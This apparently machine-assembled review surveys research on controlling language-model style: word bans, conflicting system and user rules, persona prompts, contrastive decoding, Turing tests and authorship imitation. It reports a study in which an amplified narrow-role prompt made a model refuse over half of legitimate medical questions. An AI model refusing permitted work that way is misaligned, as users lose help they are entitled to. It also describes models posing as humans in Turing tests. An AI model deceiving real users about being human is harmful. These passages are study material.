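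Telling a model not to use a word could make the model more likely to use it. An instruction such as "do not use the word *tapestry*" puts "tapestry" into the context, and models often repeat words from their context. A similar effect in people, which psychologists call ironic rebound, has a different cause. People who try not to think of a white bear tend to find the bear harder to keep out of mind. Testing whether a ban backfires in a model requires comparing the word's probability with and without the ban.

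Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for rebound in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They built 5,000 prompts that named a topic, prohibited a word and then added up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text, and they measured the probability of the forbidden word at the end in nine open models. Their main results compare that probability with its value after the longest distractions, when the ban was still in the prompt but far back. A word that appeared recently may well be more likely than one that appeared 1,000 tokens ago, whether or not anyone prohibited it.

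The choice of models weakens the claim further, because GPT-2 Small, Pythia, OPT, Bloom and GPT-NeoX are base models that had not been trained to follow instructions. They process "do not mention the Eiffel" largely as text about the Eiffel Tower. In gpt-oss-20b, a tuned OpenAI model from 2025, Mann and colleagues found either little rebound or the opposite effect.

A more careful experiment measured each word's probability both with and without the ban. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small tuned model from Alibaba, 2,500 prompts that each had one natural answer of a single word, such as "The capital of France is". The model answered each prompt normally and again with an instruction not to use that word. Rana called the word's probability without the ban the semantic pressure, $P_0$, and fitted a curve for the chance that the model would break the rule:

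$$p(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76\,P_0}}$$

According to the curve, a model told to avoid a word still uses it about 5% of the time if it would never have used it without the instruction, and about 45% of the time if it would always have used it. The curve describes averages well, but individual prompts vary widely around it.

Banning a word sometimes made it more likely. Rana took the model's most likely answer to each of 2,500 prompts and counted 624 failures. The ban had raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures and 13% of the 1,876 successes, or about one prompt in six overall. In most failures, the ban lowered the probability too little or hardly changed it.

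Rana also tested a popular explanation for why bans fail, which is that the model attends more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not". The model did so in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so this can't be what causes the failures. The first version of the paper lacked that comparison and contained several measurement errors. Rana reran all the experiments for the corrected version.

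Backfiring matters most for words the model was unlikely to use. Among the 1,004 prompts where the forbidden word started with a probability below 20%, the ban lowered that probability by an average of 2 percentage points in the successes and raised it by 41 points in the 62 failures. Averaged over all these prompts, the changes nearly cancel out, so the bans had almost no net effect. Someone who copies a long list of "AI words" into a prompt may therefore gain little from the entries that the model seldom uses. But Rana's prompts forced the model to replace the forbidden word with another single word, and a model writing prose has many more ways to avoid a word.

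When models write whole sentences, naming the forbidden words helps a great deal. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. The models played in Italian with 194 cards from the board game. When the prompt didn't list the forbidden words, the models avoided all of them in only 25% to 34% of descriptions. When it did, Gemma 3 4B succeeded 91.2% of the time, and gpt-oss-20b succeeded 97.4% of the time when it could reason before answering and 72.2% when it couldn't. The prompt also prohibited words with the same root, and these accounted for all the remaining violations by the reasoning version.

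The second and third conditions in Freeburg's experiment differ only in the sentence "Do not use em dashes". Adding it lowered the rate of em dashes in all four models, from 8.20 to 3.86 in GPT-4.1 and from 4.75 to 1.57 in DeepSeek V3. The decreases in the two newer models were tiny because almost no dashes remained after the ban on markdown. The experiments with gpt-oss-20b, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 thus give no reason to fear that naming a feature will make it more common.

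### When style competes with other rules

Models usually follow a simple style rule when nothing contradicts it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 50 tasks, using 41 pairs of incompatible rules that a program can check, such as past or present tense, bulleted or numbered lists, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". When given only one rule, in either the system prompt or the user's message, every model complied at least 94% of the time.

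The researchers then put one rule in the system prompt and the opposite rule in the user's message. Compliance with the system prompt ranged from 10% in Llama 3.1 8B to 96% in the most compliant model. To test the effect of position, they also put both rules in the user's message. Gemma 4 31B followed a rule 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system prompt than when it came first in the user's message, while Llama 3.1 8B followed it 29 points less often. A developer who puts a house style in the system prompt can therefore expect very different results from different models if a user asks for something else.

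The benefit of the system prompt grew with model size in the Gemma 4 family. The smallest of the three models showed no real difference, the middle one gained 19 points, and the largest gained 45. A system prompt phrased to stress its authority raised compliance by 27 points in gpt-oss-20b but had almost no effect in Llama 3.1 8B.

A style instruction can also interfere with rules that don't ask for the opposite style. Doan and colleagues wrote 12 response styles, such as compact prose that puts the answer first, or headed sections with numbered steps. They added these styles to 200 conversations whose system prompts already contained a checkable constraint: at most three sentences, fewer than 80 words, a numbered list, or no markdown. The assistant met the constraint 86% of the time without an added style, but only 58% of the time when the style came after the system prompt, even though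 the instructions told it to give the style lower priority.

Putting the original system prompt last, as an explicit override, raised compliance by eight points to 66%. With 200 conversations, that gain could be chance, but the original fall of 28 points almost certainly isn't. Some of the fall must come from contradictory instructions, since an assistant can't write headed sections and also avoid markdown. The constraint should still have taken precedence in those cases, and Doan and colleagues decided not to add styles to conversations that had their own system prompt.

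The same styles did no measurable harm when the constraint came from the user. In a test of 1,000 conversations, the assistant followed users' explicit instructions about format or length 86.1% of the time without a style and 86.4% with one. The styles still had a strong effect, as another model judged that 71.1% of the styled replies showed the intended style, compared with 19.4% of ordinary replies. Doan and colleagues had told the assistant to put the user's instructions first, so a clear ranking can work. It is uncertain why the ranking worked for the user's instructions and not for the system prompt's, but in the failed case both sets of instructions were in the system prompt, and the user's message contained no reminder of the constraint.

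Models can follow several prohibitions at once when the request is short, has a single turn and contains compatible rules. A Taboo card prohibits five words, and the best model avoided all of them and their relatives 97.4% of the time. Freeburg's longest prompt banned headers, bullet points, bold text, lists and em dashes, and none of the four models used markdown. Canaverde and colleagues simulated 50-turn conversations, in which accuracy fell faster with three constraints than with one. A generated style profile can contain dozens of rules, far more than any of these experiments tested, and some are likely to conflict with one another or with the task.

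## Experiments with personas and roles

Experiments with persona prompts vary widely in their results. When GPT-4.5 played an introverted young person, people who chatted with both it and a real human picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Qwen-2.5-14B still solved 91% of its math problems when it played a student who was bad at mathematics.

Researchers disagree just as much about system prompts in general. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed claims in 287 papers about what system prompts and similar instructions can do. Some papers described changing a model this way as "almost seamless", while others warned that users are "essentially operating blind". The review classified these claims but didn't test them. One likely reason for the disagreement is that a persona prompt can fail in two ways. The model may never have learned how the character writes,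 or it may have learned but respond too weakly to the prompt.

### Making a persona prompt stronger

The contrastive decoding method that Dong and colleagues developed helps to tell these failures apart, because it strengthens a prompt without rewording it. At each step, the program computes two sets of logits from the same model, the same question and the same partial answer. One set, $z_{\mathrm{sys}}$, uses the persona's system prompt. The other, $z_{\mathrm{def}}$, uses a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". The program then chooses the next token from

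$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(z_{\mathrm{sys}} + \alpha\,(z_{\mathrm{sys}} - z_{\mathrm{def}})\big)$$

The difference in brackets is the persona prompt's effect on each token, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that effect to add again. At $\alpha = 0$, the model responds to the persona prompt as usual.

Suppose a user asks a model playing a six-year-old when iron melts, and the model has so far written "It melts when it's". Suppose also that only three tokens could come next, with these invented logits:

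| Next token | Default prompt | Persona prompt | Difference | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1,538" | 5 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| "heated" | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| "really" | 1 | 3 | +2 | 5 | 7 |

Under the default prompt, the probability of "1,538" is about 87%. The persona prompt lowers it to 58%, but "1,538" is still the most likely token. Dong and colleagues ran their experiments at temperature zero, so the persona prompt alone would not change the token chosen here. At $\alpha = 1$, "really" becomes the most likely token at 79%, and at $\alpha = 2$ its probability rises to 98%.

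If the persona prompt multiplies the odds of one token against another by $m$, the strengthened prompt multiplies them by $m^{1+\alpha}$. For example, the directive discussed earlier divides the odds of an em dash by three. Strengthening it would divide them by nine at $\alpha = 1$ and by 27 at $\alpha = 2$. The probability of a dash would fall from 14% with the original directive to about 5% at $\alpha = 1$ and about 2% at $\alpha = 2$.

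But if $m$ is 1, raising it to a higher power changes nothing. A real six-year-old might say that iron melts when it's "lava". If the persona prompt doesn't make "lava" any more likely than the default prompt does, no value of $\alpha$ will help. Amplification can therefore bring out a persona only when the prompt already shifts the odds towards what the character would say, but not far enough. If the prompt shifts them towards a stereotype, amplification makes the stereotype stronger.

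### Children and weak students

In the reading-level test, five open models each wrote as people aged 6, 12, 18 and 25, with two versions of the prompt for each age. Dong and colleagues scored the texts with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates a US school grade from sentence length and syllables per word. The target for a six-year-old was grade 2.

Qwen-2.5-14B improved the most, but very unevenly across ages. As a 12-year-old middle school student, the model wrote at grade 12.9 from the prompt alone and at 6.9 with $\alpha = 2$, almost exactly the target of 7. As a six-year-old, it wrote at about grade 8 from the prompt alone and still above grade 6 with $\alpha = 2$, which is roughly the target for a 12-year-old. With one of the prompts for an 18-year-old, its text went from 2.4 grades too high to 2.9 grades too low. About three fifths of the total reduction in error came from the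 prompts for 12-year-olds.

The other models' average errors fell by 10% to 25%, compared with 47% for Qwen-2.5-14B. With the more detailed of the two prompts for a six-year-old, Llama 3.1 8B wrote at grade 3.9 without amplification and 4.1 at both higher settings. The prompt had apparently already shortened the model's words and sentences as far as it could.

By this measure, the 12-year-old persona was latent in Qwen-2.5-14B, but the six-year-old persona was at least partly absent. The measure is lenient, because a text with short words and sentences can score at grade 2 without sounding like a child.

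The weak-student test conflicts more directly with a model's training. The models answered school mathematics problems while playing a student who was either good or bad at mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Weak student, α = 0 | Weak, α = 1 | Weak, α = 2 | Strong student, α = 0 | Strong, α = 1 | Strong, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88.0 | 46.5 | 30.0 | 91.0 | 89.5 | 83.0 |
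| Qwen-2.5-14B | 91.0 | 31.5 | 11.0 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 94.5 | 44.5 | 21.5 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 83.5 | 75.5 | 65.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 19.0 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 81.5 |

The weak-student prompt had little effect on the three Qwen models until amplification strengthened it. Qwen-2.5-14B's score with that prompt fell from 91% to 31.5% at $\alpha = 1$ and to 11% at $\alpha = 2$. Amplification can damage a model's abilities in general, but that explains little of the change at $\alpha = 1$, where the same model's score as a strong student fell by only 2.5 points. At $\alpha = 2$, the strong-student score fell by 17 points, still much less than the 80-point drop for the weak student.

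A sudden change like this is consistent with a latent persona. If the prompt makes a wrong step more likely but the right step is still the most likely, a model at temperature zero keeps taking the right step. Amplification can then change the answer as soon as the wrong step becomes more likely than the right one.

With prompting alone, Olmo 3.1 32B scored only 19% as a weak student, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 43%. Dong and colleagues' claim that standard prompting can't produce weak characters is therefore true only of the Qwen models. All five models had been tuned as assistants, so tuning doesn't in itself prevent a model from playing a weak student. The difference may come from how each developer tuned its model, or from whether the tuning included instructions of this kind.

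The experiment included no base models, so it also can't show that tuning caused the Qwen models' resistance. The comparisons described earlier, in which base and tuned models continued the same human passages, are better evidence that tuning makes some styles harder to reach. But they tested imitation of a passage, and the results may not apply to a character described in a sentence or two.

A low score doesn't mean the model played the part well. A real struggling student gets the easy problems right and makes recognisable mistakes on the others, such as forgetting to carry a digit. The test counted any wrong answer as a success, so a model that wrote nonsense would have done better than one that imitated a student convincingly.

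### What amplification costs

Amplification exaggerates every difference between the two prompts, including those the user didn't want. This was clearest when Dong and colleagues gave models narrow roles, such as a medical assistant that had to refuse non-medical questions. They used 21 subject areas, with 50 legitimate and 50 off-topic questions for each.

Llama 3.1 8B refused 18% of off-topic questions with the prompt alone and 81% at $\alpha = 2$. But its acceptance of legitimate questions also fell, from 99% to 44%, so a medical assistant built this way would refuse more than half of its medical questions. Acceptance fell in every model as $\alpha$ rose, by 14 to 55 points, although Dong and colleagues write in their main discussion that it "remains stable or even increases".

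That description fits a second version of the experiment much better. This version subtracted the logits for a prompt describing an overly helpful assistant that answers everything, instead of those for the ordinary default. At $\alpha = 2$, Llama still accepted 97% of legitimate questions and refused 55% of off-topic ones. In discussing this version, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the first often worked by refusing too much.

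The second version also had weaknesses. Llama refused only 3.5% of off-topic questions written to trick it, compared with 30% in the first version. Qwen-2.5-7B accepted more questions of every kind, including off-topic ones. For writing style, this suggests that the choice of default prompt matters as much as the persona. Subtracting a general assistant prompt from a child persona might exaggerate the child's short sentences, but it might just as easily exaggerate a reluctance to explain anything.

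A fuller description can also work better than amplification. In another test, the models read either one or five statements describing a persona and then answered questions about personality, politics, ethics and risk. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far the answers moved with the persona, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.60 with one statement. Amplifying that statement at $\alpha = 2$ raised the score to 0.73, while using five statements without amplification raised it to 0.85. Five unamplified statements beat one amplified statement for all five models in the main results. The test measured opinions rather than prose, but the result is encouraging for anyone who can add detail to a prompt but can't change how the model chooses tokens.

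The gain was modest for ordinary instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Dong and colleagues report an average improvement of 5.2 points in strict accuracy at $\alpha = 1$, but the average calculated from their scores for the five models is about 3.1. Llama gained 8.5 points, and no other model gained more than 2.5.

Amplifying a prompt's effect made its wording matter less. Across five wordings of the same constraints, one model's strict accuracy ranged from about 57% to 64% without amplification and from 65% to 69% with it. Some poorly worded prompts may therefore contain enough information for the model to follow them, if their effect is strong enough.

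The method takes about twice as much computation as ordinary generation. It also needs access to the model's logits, so Dong and colleagues tested only open models. They recommend starting with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1.

### Passing as a person

Turing tests provide the best evidence that a persona prompt can work without amplification. The preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) first reported this evidence. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a longer experiment.

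In the main experiment, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The same models played with and without a persona. In both conditions, the prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also explained the game and summarised recent news. The persona version added the character of a young, fairly introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang.

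Jones and Bergen ran the experiment with psychology students and again with paid online participants, 284 people in total. The table shows how often interrogators judged the AI system to be the human.

| Model and participants | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, students | 28% | 69% |
| GPT-4.5, online | 42% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, students | 26% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, online | 47% | 65% |

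The persona made a large difference in all four comparisons. Overall, it raised the share of conversations in which interrogators judged the model to be human from 36% to 73% for GPT-4.5 and from 38% to 56% for Llama. A rate of 50% would mean that interrogators couldn't tell the model from a person. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do statistically better than ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that was judged human 23% of the time.

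Both conditions used the same weights, so GPT-4.5 was already capable of the human-like style. The plain prompt gave the model a goal but no instructions for reaching it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that models can appear human but are perhaps less able to work out what that would take.

However, this was a favourable case for a persona prompt. Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so an average persona would probably do worse. Half the games had eight messages or fewer, and each message was limited to 300 characters, which leaves little room for headings, balanced paragraphs or a closing summary. The prompt also specified slang, so part of its effect may have come from that style directive rather than the character.

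The interrogators' expectations mattered too. The interrogators most often gave linguistic style, such as typos, as the reason for their verdicts. Many people don't expect an AI to use slang or make mistakes, and nobody had told the human players to write that way. This may be why GPT-4.5 did better than real people. The test therefore shows more about what people notice than about the model's authorship signature. A classifier trained on thousands of GPT-4.5's messages might still recognise them.

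A newer model passed a similar test in Finnish with a persona that it wrote itself. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write a prompt for playing the part. They then used that prompt in every game, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. They had expected the model to fail because it would have been trained on much less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from written Finnish.

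In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out a moderate ability to detect the model. By a rough calculation, judges could still be right about twice as often as they are wrong.

Colloquial language especially misled the judges. When they based a decision on wording or grammar, they were wrong more often than right. One judge cited a missing comma and a colloquial form similar to "gonna" as signs of a human writer. Judges did better when they asked about memories, feelings and tastes, or tried to exploit known limitations of language models.

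In the Finnish experiment, ChatGPT 5.2 did identify what it would take to appear human, which seems to weaken Bergen's point. But it wrote the persona as a separate task before the game, while GPT-4.5 had to start playing immediately. The experiment also had no condition without a persona, so it can't show how much the persona helped or whether newer models still need one.

A persona can also get the surface style right and still be unconvincing. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test with rock climbers, in which the model used climbing slang fluently and got the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. More slang or a stronger version of the same prompt probably wouldn't have fixed that.

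### Variety and authenticity

Personas can produce many different styles without producing accurate ones. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had two open models rewrite test questions as 1,200 personas. Each persona combined one of 100 short character descriptions with one of 12 variations in age, education, native language, and gender or sexual identity. The prompts deliberately included no specific instructions about style.

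The rewritten questions varied more in style than the originals and differed noticeably between personas. The changes were more than decorative, because they affected how well other models answered. The researchers had checked that each rewritten passage still contained the information needed for the answer, yet some personas' questions led to consistently poor scores across models.

Truong and colleagues don't claim that the results match how such people really write. Variety is much easier than accuracy, because a model can make an elderly character and a teenager write differently by using stereotypes, even if the stereotypes are wrong. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier finding that naming a demographic group led to a better match with that group's writing than giving the model an explicit style guide. If that holds more widely, a short description of a person may sometimes work better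 than a detailed list of rules, because the rules leave out habits that the model associates with the description.

System prompts are very effective at producing obvious styles. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, Xu and Sheng (2026) used system prompts to request eight styles from Llama 3 8B: happy, sad, concise, verbose, poetic, rap, Chinese and French. GPT-4 judged that the answers followed the requested style 99% of the time. Answer quality fell only slightly, from 7.9 to 7.6 out of 10. With mixed styles, the success rate fell to 75%.

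Xu and Sheng's method, which edits the model's weights, followed mixed styles substantially better than system prompts did, scoring 92% to 95%. Across the eight single styles it scored 95%, slightly below the system prompt. Their scores therefore support their claim that the method follows styles substantially better than system prompts only for mixed styles.

The 99% doesn't conflict with the poor results for six-year-olds, because Xu and Sheng asked whether the style was present, while Dong and colleagues measured how far the text was from a target. A persona prompt can easily pass one of these tests and fail the other. A rap is easy to recognise, and a judge who only has to say whether an answer is a rap will accept a mediocre one.

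### Changing one trait without the others

A request to change one trait often changes others as well. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, developed a way to measure this separately from how much the requested trait changes. They treat a text as a point in a space where each dimension is a measurable attribute, scaled from 0 to 1. The original text is at $z_0$, the user wants it at $z^*$, and the model's rewrite ends up at $\hat z$. The steering error is the distance between the last two:

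$$\|\hat z - z^*\|$$

Part of this error lies along the direction the user asked for, because the text moved too far or not far enough. Miscalibration is that part divided by the distance the user requested. The rest of the error is at right angles to the requested direction. Orthogonality, which Chang and colleagues use to measure side effects, is this second part divided by the distance the text actually moved.

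Suppose a text scores 0.4 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in formality. The model's rewrite scores 0.6 on both. Difficulty rises by 0.2 instead of the requested 0.3, so the miscalibration is about $0.1/0.3 \approx 0.33$. Formality also rises by an unrequested 0.2. The total movement is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.28$, so the orthogonality is $0.2/0.28 \approx 0.71$.

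This is close to the best result in the main experiment, where the lowest median orthogonality for any model was 0.718, from Llama 3.3 70B. Chang and colleagues asked models to rewrite news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and plot summaries. Each of the 2,048 requests concerned three of four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Larger models were better at making changes of the right size, but their side effects were about as bad as those of smaller models. The newest models in the study were from 2025, so current models may do better.

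The label "side effects" is slightly misleading for these requests. If a user asks for three changes and the model makes one too strongly and another too weakly, the imbalance also counts towards orthogonality, even though no unrequested trait has changed. In a simpler test that covered only reading difficulty and formality, with each request naming one of the two, Llama 3.1 8B averaged just 0.147. That average makes the model look better than it is, because the model returned the original text unchanged 13% of the time, and unchanged text counts as having no side effects.

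When users asked for a text that was harder to read without mentioning formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make it more formal as well. Its steering error was also higher for requests to make a text harder but less formal (0.535) than for requests to move both in the same direction (0.404).

This tendency could help a persona prompt but make a style directive harder to follow. A user who asks the model to write as a barrister probably wants both difficult vocabulary and formality. A user who wants difficult ideas in casual language needs the model to separate traits that it usually changes together. Naming a familiar character may not help unless the model has learned one with that combination.

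Adding specific instructions on how to change each attribute, and removing a warning not to change anything else, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. But side effects remained high under every prompt.

Choosing among several attempts worked better. When Chang and colleagues generated four rewrites with Llama 3.1 8B and kept the one closest to the target, the median error was 0.404. A single attempt by the much stronger GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.429. The small model could therefore often produce a better rewrite, but was unlikely to do so in one attempt. This is another sign of a latent ability, but using it takes a lot of computation, since each doubling of the number of attempts reduced the median error by at most 0.031. The method also requires scoring the attempts reliably, which is easy for length but much harder for a personal voice.

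In the two-attribute test, training the small model to reduce its steering error cut the average error from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 for choosing the best of 128 attempts. Nearly all the improvement came from making changes of the right size. Orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, partly because the trained model no longer returned texts unchanged.

### Staying in character

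A model can start a conversation in character and gradually return to its default voice. Suppose a model playing a language tutor must keep to simple Spanish. To measure drift, a researcher can score the difficulty of each reply and see whether it rises. The questions may also get harder as the lesson goes on, so the researcher also needs to ask one of the late questions at the start of a new conversation. Any difference between the two answers then comes from the earlier part of the lesson.

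Xu and Sheng list inconsistency in long conversations as a particular weakness of system prompts. This inconsistency can develop slowly. Canaverde and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 26% over 50 turns, which is about half a per cent per turn if the fall was steady. A user who compares each reply with the previous one would hardly notice it, and a test of five or ten turns could easily miss it.

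The Turing tests show little sign of drift over 15 minutes. In a later experiment, Jones and Bergen made 205 online participants continue for the full 15 minutes, which nearly tripled the number of messages. Using the same persona, GPT-5 passed as the human 59% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 56% of the time.

For Llama, this was lower than the 65% it achieved with online participants in five-minute games. ELIZA's rate also fell, from 27% to 17%. ELIZA has no persona to maintain, so its decline suggests that interrogators do better when they have more time. Llama's rate fell by about the same amount, and either decline could be due to chance. Within the 15-minute games, the number of messages had no effect on how often interrogators were right.

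The results may differ because the experiments measured different things. Canaverde and colleagues checked whether every reply obeyed a specific rule, while an interrogator can overlook a few out-of-character messages. The Turing test conversations were also shorter, with a median of 22 messages, and the persona's slang suited the small talk that interrogators preferred.

Drift may occur because the persona prompt becomes a smaller part of the context. A 60-word prompt makes up nearly all the text before the user's first question, but only about 0.6% after 50 turns of 200 words each. Drift may also occur because the model imitates its own earlier replies. If a few of them sound like an assistant, an assistant's voice becomes the most likely way to continue. Sinha and colleagues' finding that earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes makes this plausible, although they studied running totals,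 not style.

An experiment could test whether a model drifts from a persona because the persona prompt is far back in the conversation or because the model imitates its earlier replies. The replies between the prompt and a later question would be in character in one condition and in the default voice in the other, with the same length in both. If distance causes the drift, the model should drift equally in both conditions. If imitation causes it, the model should drift mostly when the earlier replies are in the default voice, and replies in character might even help it keep the persona.

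The remedy depends on the cause. If the original persona prompt is too far back in the conversation, repeating it should help. In Canaverde and colleagues' simulated conversations, a new constraint restored accuracy only temporarily. So a recent instruction can work well even late in a conversation, but the effect of a single reminder may not last. If the model is copying its own replies, it may be better to start a new conversation or rewrite the replies that went out of character.

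Contrastive decoding might also help, since it strengthens the persona at every token. But both sets of logits depend on the same conversation history. Once that history contains many replies in the default voice, the model may favour another such reply under either the persona prompt or the default prompt. The two sets of logits would then differ little just when the persona needs strengthening, so a higher $\alpha$ would have little to amplify. Dong and colleagues tested the method on separate questions, so their results don't show how it performs in a long conversation.

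## Measuring the whole voice: imitation and revision

When a language model imitates a person, its writing tends to move a little towards that person's style but stay much closer to the model's own. Counting em dashes or measuring reading level can't show this, because a personal style consists of many small habits, most of which nobody has listed. To compare whole styles, researchers use authorship models, which estimate whether the same person wrote two texts.

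Revision tests a related ability. When models edit someone's draft, they change much more than the errors, even when users ask them to keep the author's voice. They could preserve that voice by correcting only the errors, since the author's exact words are in their context.

### How an authorship model compares texts

An authorship model converts each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, describe the usual aim of training: texts by the same author should get similar vectors, and texts by different authors should get dissimilar ones. Researchers often compare two vectors $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity:

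$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

An authorship model is trained on which texts share an author, without a definition of style, so it can use any regularity that helps, such as how often someone starts a sentence with "So" or puts a comma before "which". It can therefore detect habits that no style directive mentions and that the author may not know about. But a similarity score doesn't identify which habits differ, and the model may also rely on things other than style, such as a blogger's favourite subjects.

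LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations) is a widely used authorship model trained on millions of Reddit posts. According to *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026), LUAR builds on a language model's representation of the text and combines the parts by max-over-time pooling, which keeps each feature's highest value in the text. A habit can therefore register even if it appears only once.

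### Fifty bloggers

*PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, 2026) used LUAR to test whether prompting can make a model write like a specific person. The test covered 50 bloggers from a public collection of posts written between 1999 and 2004. For each blogger, Qwen 3 32B wrote one post on each of five topics under each of four conditions, for a total of 1,000 posts.

The topics came from the bloggers' own posts, so the prompts could give away their style. When Sawant used a post's first sentence as the prompt, a second model acting as judge accepted 50% of the generated posts as the blogger's work, even though the writing model had no other information about the blogger. Replacing the sentence with a neutral summary of the post lowered this to 22%, so the main experiment used summaries.

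In the control condition, Qwen received only the summary. In another condition, it also received five of the blogger's posts and an instruction to match their style. In a third, Qwen read up to ten posts and generated a style profile describing the blogger's tone, vocabulary, sentence structure and quirks, then wrote new posts from that profile without seeing the originals. In the last condition, it received samples from the blogger, samples from three other bloggers whose styles it should avoid, and statistics such as average sentence length.

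The table compares the results with real posts by the same blogger and by other bloggers. The trait score is the share of a blogger's five characteristic traits that the judge found in a text. The function-word score compares how often texts use 60 common words such as "the" and "of". Its two baselines come from an earlier paper on the same data, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (Sawant, 2026).

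| Text compared with the target blogger | LUAR similarity | Trait score | Judged same author | Function-word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, summary only | 0.484 | 0.384 | 22% | 0.741 |
| Qwen, five samples | 0.508 | 0.433 | 31% | 0.749 |
| Qwen, generated style profile | 0.502 | 0.542 | 29% | 0.761 |
| Qwen, samples, contrasts and statistics | 0.494 | 0.447 | 36% | 0.752 |
| A different blogger | 0.626 | 0.390 | 7% | 0.695 |
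| The same blogger | 0.756 | 0.427 | 30% | 0.742 |

LUAR rated everything Qwen wrote as less similar to the target blogger's writing than another blogger's posts were. The best method, giving Qwen five samples, raised similarity by 0.024 over the control, about a sixth of the gap between the control and a different blogger. Each of Qwen's scores has a margin of error of about 0.02, so Sawant treats the methods as statistically indistinguishable. But all four conditions used the same bloggers and topics, so a paired comparison might have confirmed a small gain.

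LUAR should be reliable enough for this comparison. In Sawant's test on real posts, two posts by the same blogger scored higher than two by different bloggers 76% of the time. With groups of five posts, which the main results use, this rose to 96%.

Prompting did have some effect on Qwen's posts. On the same kind of test, LUAR correctly matched posts meant to imitate the same blogger 92% of the time. Shared subject matter may account for some of this, because all the topics for each blogger came from that person's blog. Qwen's posts were also slightly more similar to the intended blogger's writing (0.497) than to the wrong blogger's (0.459).

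An imitation can be recognisable as an attempt at one blogger and still be less similar to that blogger than another blogger is. As a simplified example, suppose four numbers describe a text by measuring what bloggers have in common, what Qwen's outputs have in common, the habits of blogger A and the habits of blogger B. A's posts are (4, 0, 3, 0) and B's are (4, 0, 0, 3). Qwen imitates A with (3, 5, 1, 0) and B with (3, 5, 0, 1). The imitation of A is more similar to A (0.51) than to B (0.41), but B is more similar to A (0.64) than the imitation is. The two imitations have a similarity of 0.97.

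Suppose Qwen copies A's habits at full strength, so that its text becomes (3, 5, 3, 0). Its similarity to A rises only to 0.64, the same as B's. If Qwen had instead kept its weak imitation of A and lost its own habits, giving (3, 0, 1, 0), the similarity would be 0.95. In this example, adding the target's habits helps much less than removing the model's own.

### Why the generated profile won with the judge

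The judge found 54.2% of a blogger's characteristic traits in the posts Qwen wrote from a style profile, but only 42.7% in the blogger's own posts. An imitation can't be more faithful than the original, so the score must measure something other than faithfulness to the blogger's style.

Sawant attributes this result to a circular test. The judge produced the traits by reading ten of the blogger's posts and listing five distinctive features, and Qwen produced the profile in much the same way. Qwen then wrote posts with the features in its profile, and the judge checked them for the features on its own list. The two models probably pick out similar features, even though they came from different developers.

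The judge's lists varied too much for this to be the whole explanation. When Sawant had the judge list traits three times for each of ten bloggers, the average overlap between lists was 0.22, where 1 means identical lists, or fewer than two shared traits out of five. Qwen's posts can't have scored well by matching one fixed list, so they probably contained a high concentration of the mannerisms that any such list would include.

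The instructions encouraged this by requiring Qwen to follow every detail of the profile, but a person who likes ellipses doesn't use them in every post. One blogger had marked an anniversary with a list of links to posts from a year earlier. Qwen, writing from the profile, began with "Cheers!!!" and then reflected on how time flies.

The traits also didn't distinguish the target blogger well, since other bloggers' posts contained 39.0% of them, nearly as many as the target's own posts. The function-word score has a similar problem, because Qwen scored 0.741 with no information about the blogger and the real blogger scored 0.742. A method can therefore score well on either measure without making the text more recognisable as one person's work. The profile may still satisfy someone who wants a few obvious mannerisms. Sawant didn't ask human readers which version sounded most like the blogger.

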